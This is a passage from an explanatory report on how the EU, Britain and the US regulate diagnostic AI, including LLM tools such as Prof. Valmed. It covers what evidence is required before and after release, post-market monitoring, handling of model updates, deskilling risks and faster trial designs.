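The treatment tools have a different problem. The FDA asks for goals and a statistical plan, but the notice doesn't require a control group. Patients often join a programme when their readings are unusually high, and such readings tend to fall by themselves, an effect called regression to the mean. When readings follow a bell curve and the overall average stays the same:

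Expected second reading = average + *r* × (first reading − average)

Here *r* is the correlation between two readings of the same person. In an invented example, patients' blood pressure readings average 140, the clinic enrols a group whose first readings average 160, and *r* is 0.7. The group's second readings should average 140 + 0.7 × 20, or 154, even without treatment, so a six-point fall is not evidence that the device works. Comparing the group with similar patients at clinics that don't use the device would help to separate the device's effect from this expected fall. Randomly choosing which clinics get the device first would do so more reliably.

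## What European and British regulators ask for

In the European Union, software that suggests diagnoses for a particular patient is normally a medical device, with no exemption like the American one for software whose suggestions a doctor can check. The maker usually needs a certificate from an outside body before selling it. The United Kingdom also treats such software as a device, and a separate organisation advises the National Health Service (NHS) on whether it is worth using.

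### Risk classes and notified bodies

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, passed in 2017, has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Its Rule 11 puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

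Read literally, this would put a lot of diagnostic software in class III, because missing almost any serious disease can kill. The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of representatives of the member states, takes a milder approach in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025). It bases the class on both the patient's condition and how much the software's information counts in the decision, as RAPS's *Classifying software under MDR, IVDR* explains.

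| Patient's condition | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Software that drives care might help a doctor reach a diagnosis or sort patients by urgency, while software that informs care only supplies options or background. The guidance is not legally binding.

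The software's regulatory class depends on what its maker claims it does, not on how it works, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026). A maker may therefore be able to lower the class without changing any code, by describing the tool as support for the doctor's diagnosis.

A device can be sold throughout the EU once it carries the CE mark, which the maker attaches after showing that the product is safe and fulfils its medical purpose, as the German technology association VDE explains. No EU agency approves devices. The maker checks class I devices itself, but a notified body has to certify devices in higher classes. Notified bodies are testing organisations, many of them private companies, that national authorities appoint and supervise. The maker chooses the notified body and pays its fees, which gives that body some incentive to satisfy its customers.

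### What the clinical evaluation has to show

The maker has to write a clinical evaluation, which the notified body reviews. EU guidance from 2020 divides the evidence for software into three parts. For a program that measures nodules on lung scans and estimates the risk of cancer, they would be:

- **Valid clinical association:** the program's output has a real link to the condition. Published research showing that larger, faster-growing nodules are more often cancer might be enough.
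- **Technical performance:** the program reliably produces the right output from its input. It should measure the same nodule correctly on scans from different machines.
- **Clinical performance:** the output is useful for the intended purpose in the intended patients. Here the maker would report sensitivity and specificity against a reference standard such as biopsy.

An LLM is harder to fit into this scheme. Linking its output to a disease is easy for any one diagnosis, but an LLM can name thousands of diagnoses. Tests of technical performance would have to check whether it invents facts and whether it gives the same advice when a doctor words the same case differently.

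None of the three parts requires proof that patients recover more often. The regulation requires a clinical benefit, but "outcome(s) related to diagnosis" can count as one. A maker can therefore meet the requirement with good evidence of accuracy, even if nobody has tested whether doctors act on the output.

Existing data can be enough, whether it comes from published studies, tests on stored scans or records, or an equivalent device. To claim equivalence, the maker has to show that the two devices have similar technical, biological and clinical characteristics, including similar algorithms. That would be difficult for LLMs from two rival companies, since neither company is likely to let the other examine its model.

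For class III devices, the law normally requires a new clinical investigation, meaning a study of the device in people. A maker can avoid one if, for example, the device is a modified version of its own earlier product, the two are equivalent and the existing evidence is sufficient. Class IIa and IIb devices don't automatically need a new investigation, but the maker has to justify its evidence, and the notified body can refuse a certificate if that evidence has a gap. The maker of the lung program could probably rely on stored scans for a slightly improved version. It would have much more trouble justifying the use of old reader studies if the new version cleared scans without a radiologist.

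### Prof. Valmed

Prof. Valmed, the LLM tool that made doctors faster but not significantly more accurate in a randomised trial, received its CE mark in March 2025. Harvey (2025) reports in *World's First Regulatory Clearance for a Large Language Model Medical Device* that it was the first LLM device to get regulatory clearance anywhere. VDE (2025), which advised the company, announced that a notified body had certified the tool in class IIb. Ventilators and infusion pumps are typical of that class.

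*Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device* (heise online) describes an LLM that searches a database of validated medical sources and gives references with its answers. Its intended users are medical professionals, who receive recommendations on diagnosis. The references help a doctor check a recommendation, but the model can still use the wrong source for the patient.

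Class IIb fits a tool that drives care in critical conditions. A tool that covers much of medicine will encounter some of these conditions, so it presumably belongs in class IIb rather than class III only because the doctor, not the software, makes the diagnosis. That distinction matters because class III would normally have required a clinical investigation. The distinction is less convincing if doctors tend to accept the tool's suggestions, and the trial found signs that many did.

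Little of the evidence behind the certificate is public. The EU requires a public summary of clinical evidence only for class III devices and implants. The instructions for use of a class IIb device must describe its performance, but a hospital has no right to see the full clinical evaluation. The trial results appeared 18 months after the CE mark, so they were not part of the published evidence for it. They also do not show that the notified body made a mistake, because a tool can perform as its maker claims without being better than the resources doctors already use.

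### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 counts AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body. That covers almost all diagnostic AI in class IIa and above. The maker will have to:

- manage risks throughout the product's life
- use training and test data that represent the intended patients well enough
- keep technical documents and build in automatic logs
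- tell users how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups
- make the system robust and secure
- design it so that people can oversee it and override its output.

The oversight rules specifically require that staff be able to remain aware of automation bias. Whether they can depends partly on design. MedPage Today reports that only 36% of the doctors asked about Prof. Valmed in the trial found it easy to fix mistakes when using it.

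These duties were due to start in August 2027 for medical devices, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 because standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An LLM tool may lose this exemption sooner than an image reader if its maker keeps replacing the underlying model. By August 2027, the European Commission must also specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that makers don't have to meet the same requirement twice.

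### The proposed reform of device law

A further reform may remove most of these duties from device makers before they take effect. In December 2025, the Commission proposed reforming the device regulation to make it the main law for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The proposal would move medical devices to the part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties do not apply directly, so similar duties would bind makers only if device law included them. Parliament had already sought a single set of rules in the negotiations over the July amendments, while the Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep both laws in force, according to the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* of the industry body MedTech Europe.

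A single set of rules would save manufacturers work. But the reform could weaken the AI Act's requirement to report accuracy for particular groups. That information would be especially useful to a hospital that can't see a device's clinical evaluation. In *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), the campaign group Health Action International warned that inconsistent standards could delay the use of AI in healthcare, because people need to trust it first.

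The proposal would also rewrite Rule 11. A Commission official quoted by RAPS said the aim was to keep software that has little effect on patients out of the high classes. Lawyers expect a modest change. Almost all medical software would remain in class IIa or above, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, and equivalence would still be difficult to claim.

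Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's text when it voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The German testing association TÜV-Verband objected that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could put patients at risk. Testing organisations earn money from such checks. The existing device rules still apply because the full Parliament has yet to vote, which it aims to do in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU (2026).

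### Permission to sell in Britain

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates the sale of medical devices in the United Kingdom. Great Britain's device regulations date from 2002 and follow EU rules that the EU has since replaced, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. Under the 2002 rules, makers have been able to put much of their software in class I and declare its compliance themselves. The MHRA has long planned to move more software into higher classes. Great Britain also accepts CE marks, so a tool like Prof. Valmed doesn't need a second certificate.

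The MHRA uses a test programme called the AI Airlock to find out where these rules work badly for AI. Developers bring real products, and the agency works through the regulatory problems with them. Taking part does not give a company permission to sell. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*. The report recommends clearer guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a maker describes future updates and how it will test them, so that it doesn't need a new assessment for each one. For an LLM tool, it is hard to define in advance which changes the plan covers, because a new underlying model could alter the tool's answers on any disease. A third phase is funded at £1.2 million a year until 2029, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026).

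The MHRA also set up an independent National Commission on regulating AI in healthcare. Of the 761 respondents to its call for evidence, 73% disagreed that the current rules were sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Respondents chose to take part, so this is weak evidence of what doctors or patients in general think.

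In September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended a staged rollout of new AI tools, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA (MLex, *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says*, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law, and the government is due to respond separately (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026).

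### Advice on whether to pay

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether products work well enough to justify their cost to the NHS, which is a separate question from whether they can legally be sold. Its evidence standards framework sorts digital tools by what they do. Tools that save staff time need the least evidence, those that help people look after their own health need more, and those that diagnose, treat or guide care need the most. For this last group, NICE looks for studies of effectiveness and signs that the benefits also appear in everyday use.

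NICE does not always require a randomised trial. Its AI adviser Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir said that people want robust evidence comparing AI with "ground truth", according to Citeline's *Companies Must Establish A ‘Realistic Value Proposition’ For AI Products, NICE Says*. That is reasonable if the only doubt is about accuracy, but it would not have been enough for the chest X-ray software in the LungIMPACT trial, which sped up reports without getting patients diagnosed sooner.

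NICE can also recommend a promising tool for use while hospitals collect more evidence. Under *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, a NICE committee considers whether the tool could meet a real need at a reasonable cost and whether the NHS can manage the risks of early use. The committee can instead limit the tool to research or reject it. Hospitals do not have to buy a tool recommended this way.

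In May 2025, for example, NICE conditionally recommended DERM, which assesses images of skin lesions, for sorting patients urgently referred for suspected skin cancer (NICE, 2026). NICE's accompanying plan lists the most important gaps in the evidence and the studies and NHS data that could fill them.

As with Dexcom's screening data, the results will reveal missed cases only if hospitals also check the patients DERM clears. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 of these patients has cancer, hospitals would need to follow about 3,000 of them long enough for any missed cancer to become obvious, and find no cancers.

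Early products often lack evidence that they improve on current care. *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* (2026) found that a lack of effectiveness data was the most common of the evidence gaps NICE had classed as essential (56%, or 15 cases). Either nobody had compared the tool with standard care, or the studies were too short.

### One LLM under three sets of rules

European and British rules differ sharply from American ones for an LLM that reads a doctor's typed notes, suggests diagnoses and cites its sources, if it meets the four American criteria for exemption.

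| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device | No | Yes | Yes |
| Check before sale | None | Notified body | Depends on the class; a CE mark is enough |
| Clinical evidence before sale | None | Clinical evaluation, often from existing data | Clinical evaluation, often from existing data |
| Monitoring by the maker after sale | Not required | Required | Required |

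If the LLM repeatedly misses meningitis and a patient dies, EU and British rules require a maker that learns of the death to investigate it, report it to the authorities and, if the tool caused it, correct the fault. The American maker would have no such duty under device law, though patients might sue.

All three systems depend on the maker's stated purpose, so probably none of them will cover a general-purpose chatbot, even if a doctor pastes the same notes into it.

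## How much evidence should come before release, and how much after

Makers can sell diagnostic AI in the United States, the European Union and Britain before anyone has shown that it helps patients. Doctors, hospitals, companies and researchers disagree about whether to change this. The FDA asked 26 questions in its August 2026 paper on generative AI, as Lenz notes, and received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Some want trials that measure patients' health before release, some want the evidence required to depend on the tool's risk, and some want early release with monitoring.

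### Trials of patients' health first

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that a tool is ready when it has shown lasting benefit to patients, and that FDA clearance alone is not enough. The best argument for this is that accurate tools have often disappointed in ways that accuracy tests could not have revealed. Radiologists used computer-aided detection on most Medicare mammograms for years before Lehman's large study found no benefit. British family doctors stopped using the AI stethoscope, and faster chest X-ray reports in England did not lead to faster cancer diagnoses.

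The timing of evidence matters because a maker that already has permission to sell its tool has little reason to risk a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that FDA clearance often allows makers to sell in poorer countries, where nobody may have tested the tool on local patients.

The main difficulty with requiring a large trial of every device before release is the number of patients needed. The FDA has authorised roughly 1,600 AI devices. If each needed a trial with 20,500 patients per group, the size a trial in Kenya would have needed to detect a modest benefit, the trials would need about 66 million patients in total. Smaller trials would be enough for many devices, but requiring the same trial for all of them would mean spending a lot of effort on software that does little more than measure.

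### Evidence in proportion to risk

In *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*, the American Medical Association (AMA) calls for governance in proportion to a system's intended use and potential harm, with monitoring throughout its life. The AMA doesn't see monitoring as a replacement for testing before release. Its chief executive, John Whyte, wrote that physicians must be able to trust that someone has rigorously evaluated a system before it enters patient care, according to *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*.

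This approach makes sense because the same error does more damage when no clinician reviews the output.

Almost every lobby group says it wants "risk-based" rules, but they mean different things by it. MedTech Dive summarised more than 100 comments on an earlier FDA request about how to measure AI devices in real use. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, thought existing quality rules were enough. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association wanted special monitoring only in special circumstances, and suggested that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, might need none. The American Hospital Association (AHA) wanted makers' monitoring to range from periodic retesting to constant surveillance, depending on the device.

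The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, commented on the 2026 paper. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports rating tools by their independence and the consequences of a mistake, but opposes sharp cut-offs because makers would design products to fall just below them. The Chamber also doesn't want the FDA to assume that a tool is riskier because patients use it. A chatbot that collects information for a later appointment is less dangerous than one that tells a patient to change a dose. That is a fair point, and it would put AMIE's history-taking in Boston fairly low on the scale.

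It is hard to decide how much evidence to require for AI assistants that advise doctors. The AHA suggested that the FDA focus on devices that diagnose or treat disease and leave out clinical decision support. Under that approach, an LLM that reads a doctor's notes and fails to suggest meningitis might not be monitored at all. The principle that riskier tools need more evidence therefore gives little guidance until someone decides how risky such an assistant is.

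### Early release with monitoring

Rohit Chandra, chief digital officer of the Cleveland Clinic, said that health systems need room to experiment and should accept that some efforts will fail (Kayser 2026, in *AI Chief*). He was talking about AI in general, but others have made proposals specific to diagnostic tools. One petition asked the FDA to stop requiring premarket notification, the 510(k) step, for radiology software that detects, diagnoses or triages, according to comments by the American College of Radiology (2026). The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward.

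One argument for collecting some of the evidence after release is that developers replace models faster than researchers can finish trials, so requiring a trial of each version would leave patients with old versions or none. Another is that many patients now get poor care. If a tool would catch diseases that their clinicians miss, each month of testing before release also harms patients, although nobody can identify which ones.

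Paragon Health Institute, a health policy think tank, takes a narrower view and would keep the review before release while adding inspections for devices whose outputs give objective grounds for concern. For this, the FDA could use its existing power under Section 522 of the main federal device law to require a maker to collect and analyse data on a product already on sale.

Some patients also want more monitoring after release. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, told the FDA that approval is "the starting line." He also asked for testing across diverse populations, so he was not offering to accept weaker evidence before release in return for more monitoring.

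### Can monitoring detect harm?

The FDA is considering three kinds of monitoring for generative AI, according to Crowell & Moring. Makers could repeat their benchmark tests against thresholds fixed in advance. Clinicians could review a sample of real inputs and outputs. Makers could also watch for drift caused by changes in patients, data or the underlying model. Hospitals often track simpler measures, such as how many alerts a tool raises and how many of them clinicians dismiss.

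All of these checks can catch a tool that has broken. If a sepsis model normally flags 5% of patients and suddenly flags 15%, someone should investigate. But none of them counts missed diagnoses. A clinician who reviews a transcript can't see a symptom that nobody asked about. Reviewers of notes in Kenya and Nigeria had the same problem.

Suppose a tool makes clinicians careless, and the share of visits with a missed serious diagnosis rises from 1.0% to 1.5%. By the sample-size formula used above for the Kenyan trial, researchers would need about 7,700 visits with the tool and 7,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. They would also have to follow every patient long enough for any missed disease to become obvious.

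If hospitals learn of only one missed diagnosis in five, the observed rates are 0.2% and 0.3%, and the number of visits needed in each group grows to about 39,000. Worse, the share they learn of may change. If it fell from 20% to 13% when they adopted the tool, the data would no longer show the rise in missed diagnoses.

A widely used tool could reach 7,700 visits in a day, so waiting for missed diseases to appear would take longer than collecting the visits. In an invented example, clinicians could use a tool in 10,000 visits a day, and missed diseases take 90 days to come to light. A health service could release the tool everywhere, or start with clinics that see 200 patients a day and compare them with similar clinics without the tool. The smaller release would take 39 days to reach 7,700 visits, so it would give an answer after 129 days, compared with 91 days for the full release.

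| | If the tool raises misses from 1.0% to 1.5% | If it lowers misses from 1.5% to 1.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Release everywhere, with full follow-up | 4,550 extra misses before anyone stops it | No delay in the benefit |
| Small release, with full follow-up | About 130 extra misses | About 6,300 misses that a wide release would have prevented |
| Release everywhere, without follow-up | 18,250 extra misses a year, with no end date | No delay in the benefit |

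On these numbers, advocates of early release have a good case, provided that the follow-up happens and the tool is at least about as likely to help as to harm. Without follow-up, the case is much weaker. The example also makes a wide release look better than it is. With no clinics left without the tool, researchers would have to compare the results with earlier years, when the patients, the season or the staffing may have been different. The example also leaves out the possibility that the tool makes no difference, which several of the trials suggest is common. In that case, early release adds costs and false alarms without a benefit.

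Searching records for missed diagnoses is cheaper than following every patient. Liberman and Newman-Toker (2018) proposed a method called SPADE (Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error), which looks for pairs of visits that suggest a missed diagnosis. For example, a hospital might count the patients it sent home with dizziness who had a stroke within 30 days. A rise in that count after the hospital introduces a new tool would be a warning. The method works only for symptom-disease pairs that someone has thought of in advance, and it misses patients who go to a different hospital the second time.

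### How well hospitals monitor their tools

Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of about 2,400 American hospitals, 65% of which used AI or other predictive models. Among these users, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked it for bias. In the following year's survey, about four in five users reported some evaluation after launch. This higher figure may not mean more thorough evaluation, because the hospitals were describing their own work and one that only counted alerts could have answered yes.

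Reports of harm don't fill the gap. Babic and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's adverse event reports for about 950 AI devices and concluded that the database was not good enough to judge whether the devices were safe and effective. Missed diagnoses are especially unlikely to be reported to the database, for the same reasons that they seldom lead to recalls.

Hospitals and makers each want the other to do more of the work. Provider groups told the FDA in October 2026 that developers should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because they are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The AHA had earlier warned that rural hospitals in particular may lack the staff for monitoring. Kellie Owens, an ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic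 centres like hers scrutinise their tools closely. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but in her experience they don't always. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents technology companies, acknowledged in a letter to the FDA that few established protocols set out who should monitor generative AI tools or how, but it opposed burdensome mandates (CTA).

A clinic with two doctors can't audit an LLM, as the hospitals rightly say. The model's maker can't do it alone because the hospital holds the records of what happened to the patients. Any workable arrangement needs the hospital to share patients' outcomes and the maker to pay for most of the analysis.

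Locked models probably need monitoring too, because changes in patients and images can make an unchanged model fail. The model for blocked kidneys in infants failed its silent trial for this reason.

### Does evidence survive an update?

AI Consult's trial tested GPT-4o and finished enrolling patients in July 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and the trial's results came out in 2026. A clinic that reads them today would almost certainly install a newer model than the one tested.

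Device law has a partial answer for planned changes. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA expects a plan to have three parts:

- a description of the changes
- a protocol for making and testing each one, with pass marks
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will limit the risks.

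The plan for a lung-scan program might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as sensitivity on a fixed set of test scans stays within two percentage points of the original. It could not allow retraining the program to detect heart disease, because that would change the intended use. AdvaMed wants the FDA to use these plans so that patients get improvements promptly, according to 24x7.

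LLMs are harder to plan for. As Crowell & Moring point out, the maker has to submit the plan with its first application, when the model it will be using in two years may not exist yet. A useful plan would therefore have to specify the tests any replacement must pass, rather than describe the replacement.

Passing a benchmark again would not be enough to carry over a trial result, because a trial also measures what clinicians do with the advice. A more convincing set of tests for a new version of a tool like AI Consult might be:

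1. Run the notes from the trial through both versions.
2. Where the advice differs, ask experts to choose between the two without knowing which is which.
3. Compare how often each version interrupts the clinician, and how long its messages are.
4. Run the new version silently on current patients.
5. Randomly give some clinicians the new version and see whether they follow its advice as often.

Suppose the new version gives materially different advice in 470 of 4,700 visits, and experts prefer the new advice in 300 of those and the old advice in 170. The trial result still applies reasonably well to the 90% of visits where the advice is materially the same, and the experts' choices suggest that the new version would do somewhat better in the other 10%. Someone should still review the 170 visits closely, since a few dangerous mistakes could matter more than many small improvements.

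The Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA for examples of when silent running, which it calls shadow mode, provides enough evidence. Unlike a new kind of tool, an update like this one is a good candidate, because a trial has already measured how clinicians respond.

In Kenya, only the first check of each visit can be fairly replayed from old notes, because clinicians changed their notes after seeing an alert. Replay is even more limited for a chatbot like AMIE, because a new model would ask different questions and the old transcript doesn't contain the patient's answers to them.

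Makers should compare each new version with the version tested in the trial, not with the previous version. Otherwise, small losses in performance could build up over successive updates, as they can when the FDA's 510(k) process clears each device by comparing it with an earlier one.

Findings about the clinics and hospitals where a tool is used probably stay valid longer than findings about its accuracy. A better model makes an old accuracy figure obsolete, but it doesn't give a family doctor more time to take out an AI stethoscope, or a hospital more CT scanners. Clinicians in Kenya might follow more of a newer model's advice, but a maker that expects this should test it.

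### Compared with whom?

Isaac Kohane of Harvard argued in a 2024 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, "Compared with What?", that we should measure AI against the health care patients have now. A tool can be worse than a specialist and still better than the clinician most patients see, or than no clinician at all.

A fair test of a tool that advises clinicians compares their performance with it to the same clinicians' performance without it. The trials in Kenya and Nigeria used a version of this comparison, and their results were weaker than tests of the model alone would have suggested. The tool doesn't need to outperform an expert panel, but outperforming doctors who can't use reference books, as in Microsoft's first study, is not enough.

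The comparison with no care is the most favourable to AI. It is also the easiest to misuse, because some people who use a chatbot would otherwise have seen a doctor. In an invented example, 1,000 people with a serious illness use a chatbot that gets 60% of them to treatment. Without the chatbot, *x* of them would have seen a clinician, 80% of those *x* would have been treated, and the rest of the 1,000 would have had no treatment. The chatbot therefore increases the number of people treated only if *x* is below 750.

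Extra people treated = 600 − 0.8*x*

Suppose a chatbot gets 600 of its users treated. Without it, 80% of those who saw a clinician would have been treated, and the other users would have gone untreated. The chatbot then gets 440 more people treated if 200 users would have seen a clinician, but 120 fewer if 900 would have, and it breaks even at 750. A maker that justifies a tool by pointing to people without doctors should therefore show who its users are and what they would have done otherwise.

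People without a doctor still have the internet, and the LLM users in Bean's experiment did no better than people who used their normal resources. Newer models may well do better, but even that minimum standard, improving on what people already use, has to be tested. The Chamber of Commerce adds that a chatbot can do harm by sending too many people to hospital. That harm falls mostly on places with few doctors, where the case for AI is otherwise strongest.

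A shortage of doctors is also a poor reason to skip trials. The Kenyan trial enrolled thousands of patients within months, in clinics where few patients see a doctor.

### Do users lose their skills?

A trial measures how people work with a tool in their first weeks or months, but the way they work may change after that. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a change at four Polish centres. Doctors use colonoscopy to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, examinations were randomly assigned, by date, to be done with or without AI.

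The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

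Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for factors including patients' age and sex. One explanation is that the doctors had got used to waiting for the software to point things out.

The study can't establish this. Patients were randomly assigned to have AI or not within the later period, but they weren't randomly assigned to the earlier or later period. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, detection was lower in the later period than before, although randomised trials have generally found that such software increases it. The doctors' skills may have declined so much that AI no longer made up for it, but a change in the patients or the workload is at least as likely. Comparison with centres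 that did not introduce AI in those months would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study included none.

A fall of six points within three months would be serious if it was real, so there is good reason to repeat the study with more doctors and a control group before using it as grounds to keep AI out of colonoscopy.

Clinicians can also learn from a tool, as they seem to have done with AI Consult in the first Kenyan study. An assistant that explains what a clinician overlooked may help them form a habit of checking for it, whereas a tool that marks findings with a box on a screen may replace their own habit of looking. This is a guess, since nobody has compared the two kinds of tool directly.

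Researchers can measure either effect by switching the tool off on randomly chosen days over a year or more. Loss of skill matters most for tools that are sometimes unavailable or that cover only some of the diseases a doctor has to notice. Trainees deserve separate study because they may never acquire the skill.

### Faster trials

Health services rarely introduce a tool everywhere on the same day, and they can use the delay to learn something. In a stepped-wedge trial, chance decides the order in which clinics get the tool:

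| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics in group A | No tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Clinics in group B | No tool | No tool | Tool | Tool |
| Clinics in group C | No tool | No tool | No tool | Tool |

In months 2 and 3, researchers can compare clinics that have the tool with clinics that are still waiting. Managers are more willing to take part because every clinic eventually gets it. The staggered rollout also partly addresses the case for early release, because the first patients benefit at once while patients at the waiting clinics provide the control group that ordinary monitoring lacks.

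Introducing the tool to clinics in stages has weaknesses. Because more clinics have the tool in later months, a bad flu season in month 4 could look like harm from the tool unless the analysis adjusts for the month. Once every clinic has the tool, there is no control group, so the trial can't measure slow effects such as loss of skill. If the maker updates the model in month 3, the result will combine the effects of two versions.

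A platform trial handles updates better. Researchers keep one trial running and add or drop treatments, rather than setting up a new trial for each one. The British RECOVERY trial did this for Covid-19. It began in March 2020, and by June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen.

A network of clinics could test diagnostic assistants in the same way. Each new version would join as another trial group, and researchers would drop those that performed poorly. With 7,700 visits per group, testing three tools against a shared control group would take 30,800 visits, compared with 46,200 for three separate trials. Researchers would have to compare each version with control patients from the same months, since care changes over time. Rival companies would also have to accept the same outcome measures, and someone would have to pay for the clinics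 between tests.

Once a tool has shown a benefit, the platform could compare its old and new versions by choosing one at random for each visit. Clinicians would often not notice the difference, so there would be less reason to randomise whole clinics, and the trial could be smaller.

Neither design shortens the time outcomes take to appear. Treatment failure in Kenya took up to 14 days to appear, so a platform could test several versions of AI Consult in a year. Interval cancers in Sweden took up to two years, by which time a company that updates its mammography software every six months would have released four more versions.
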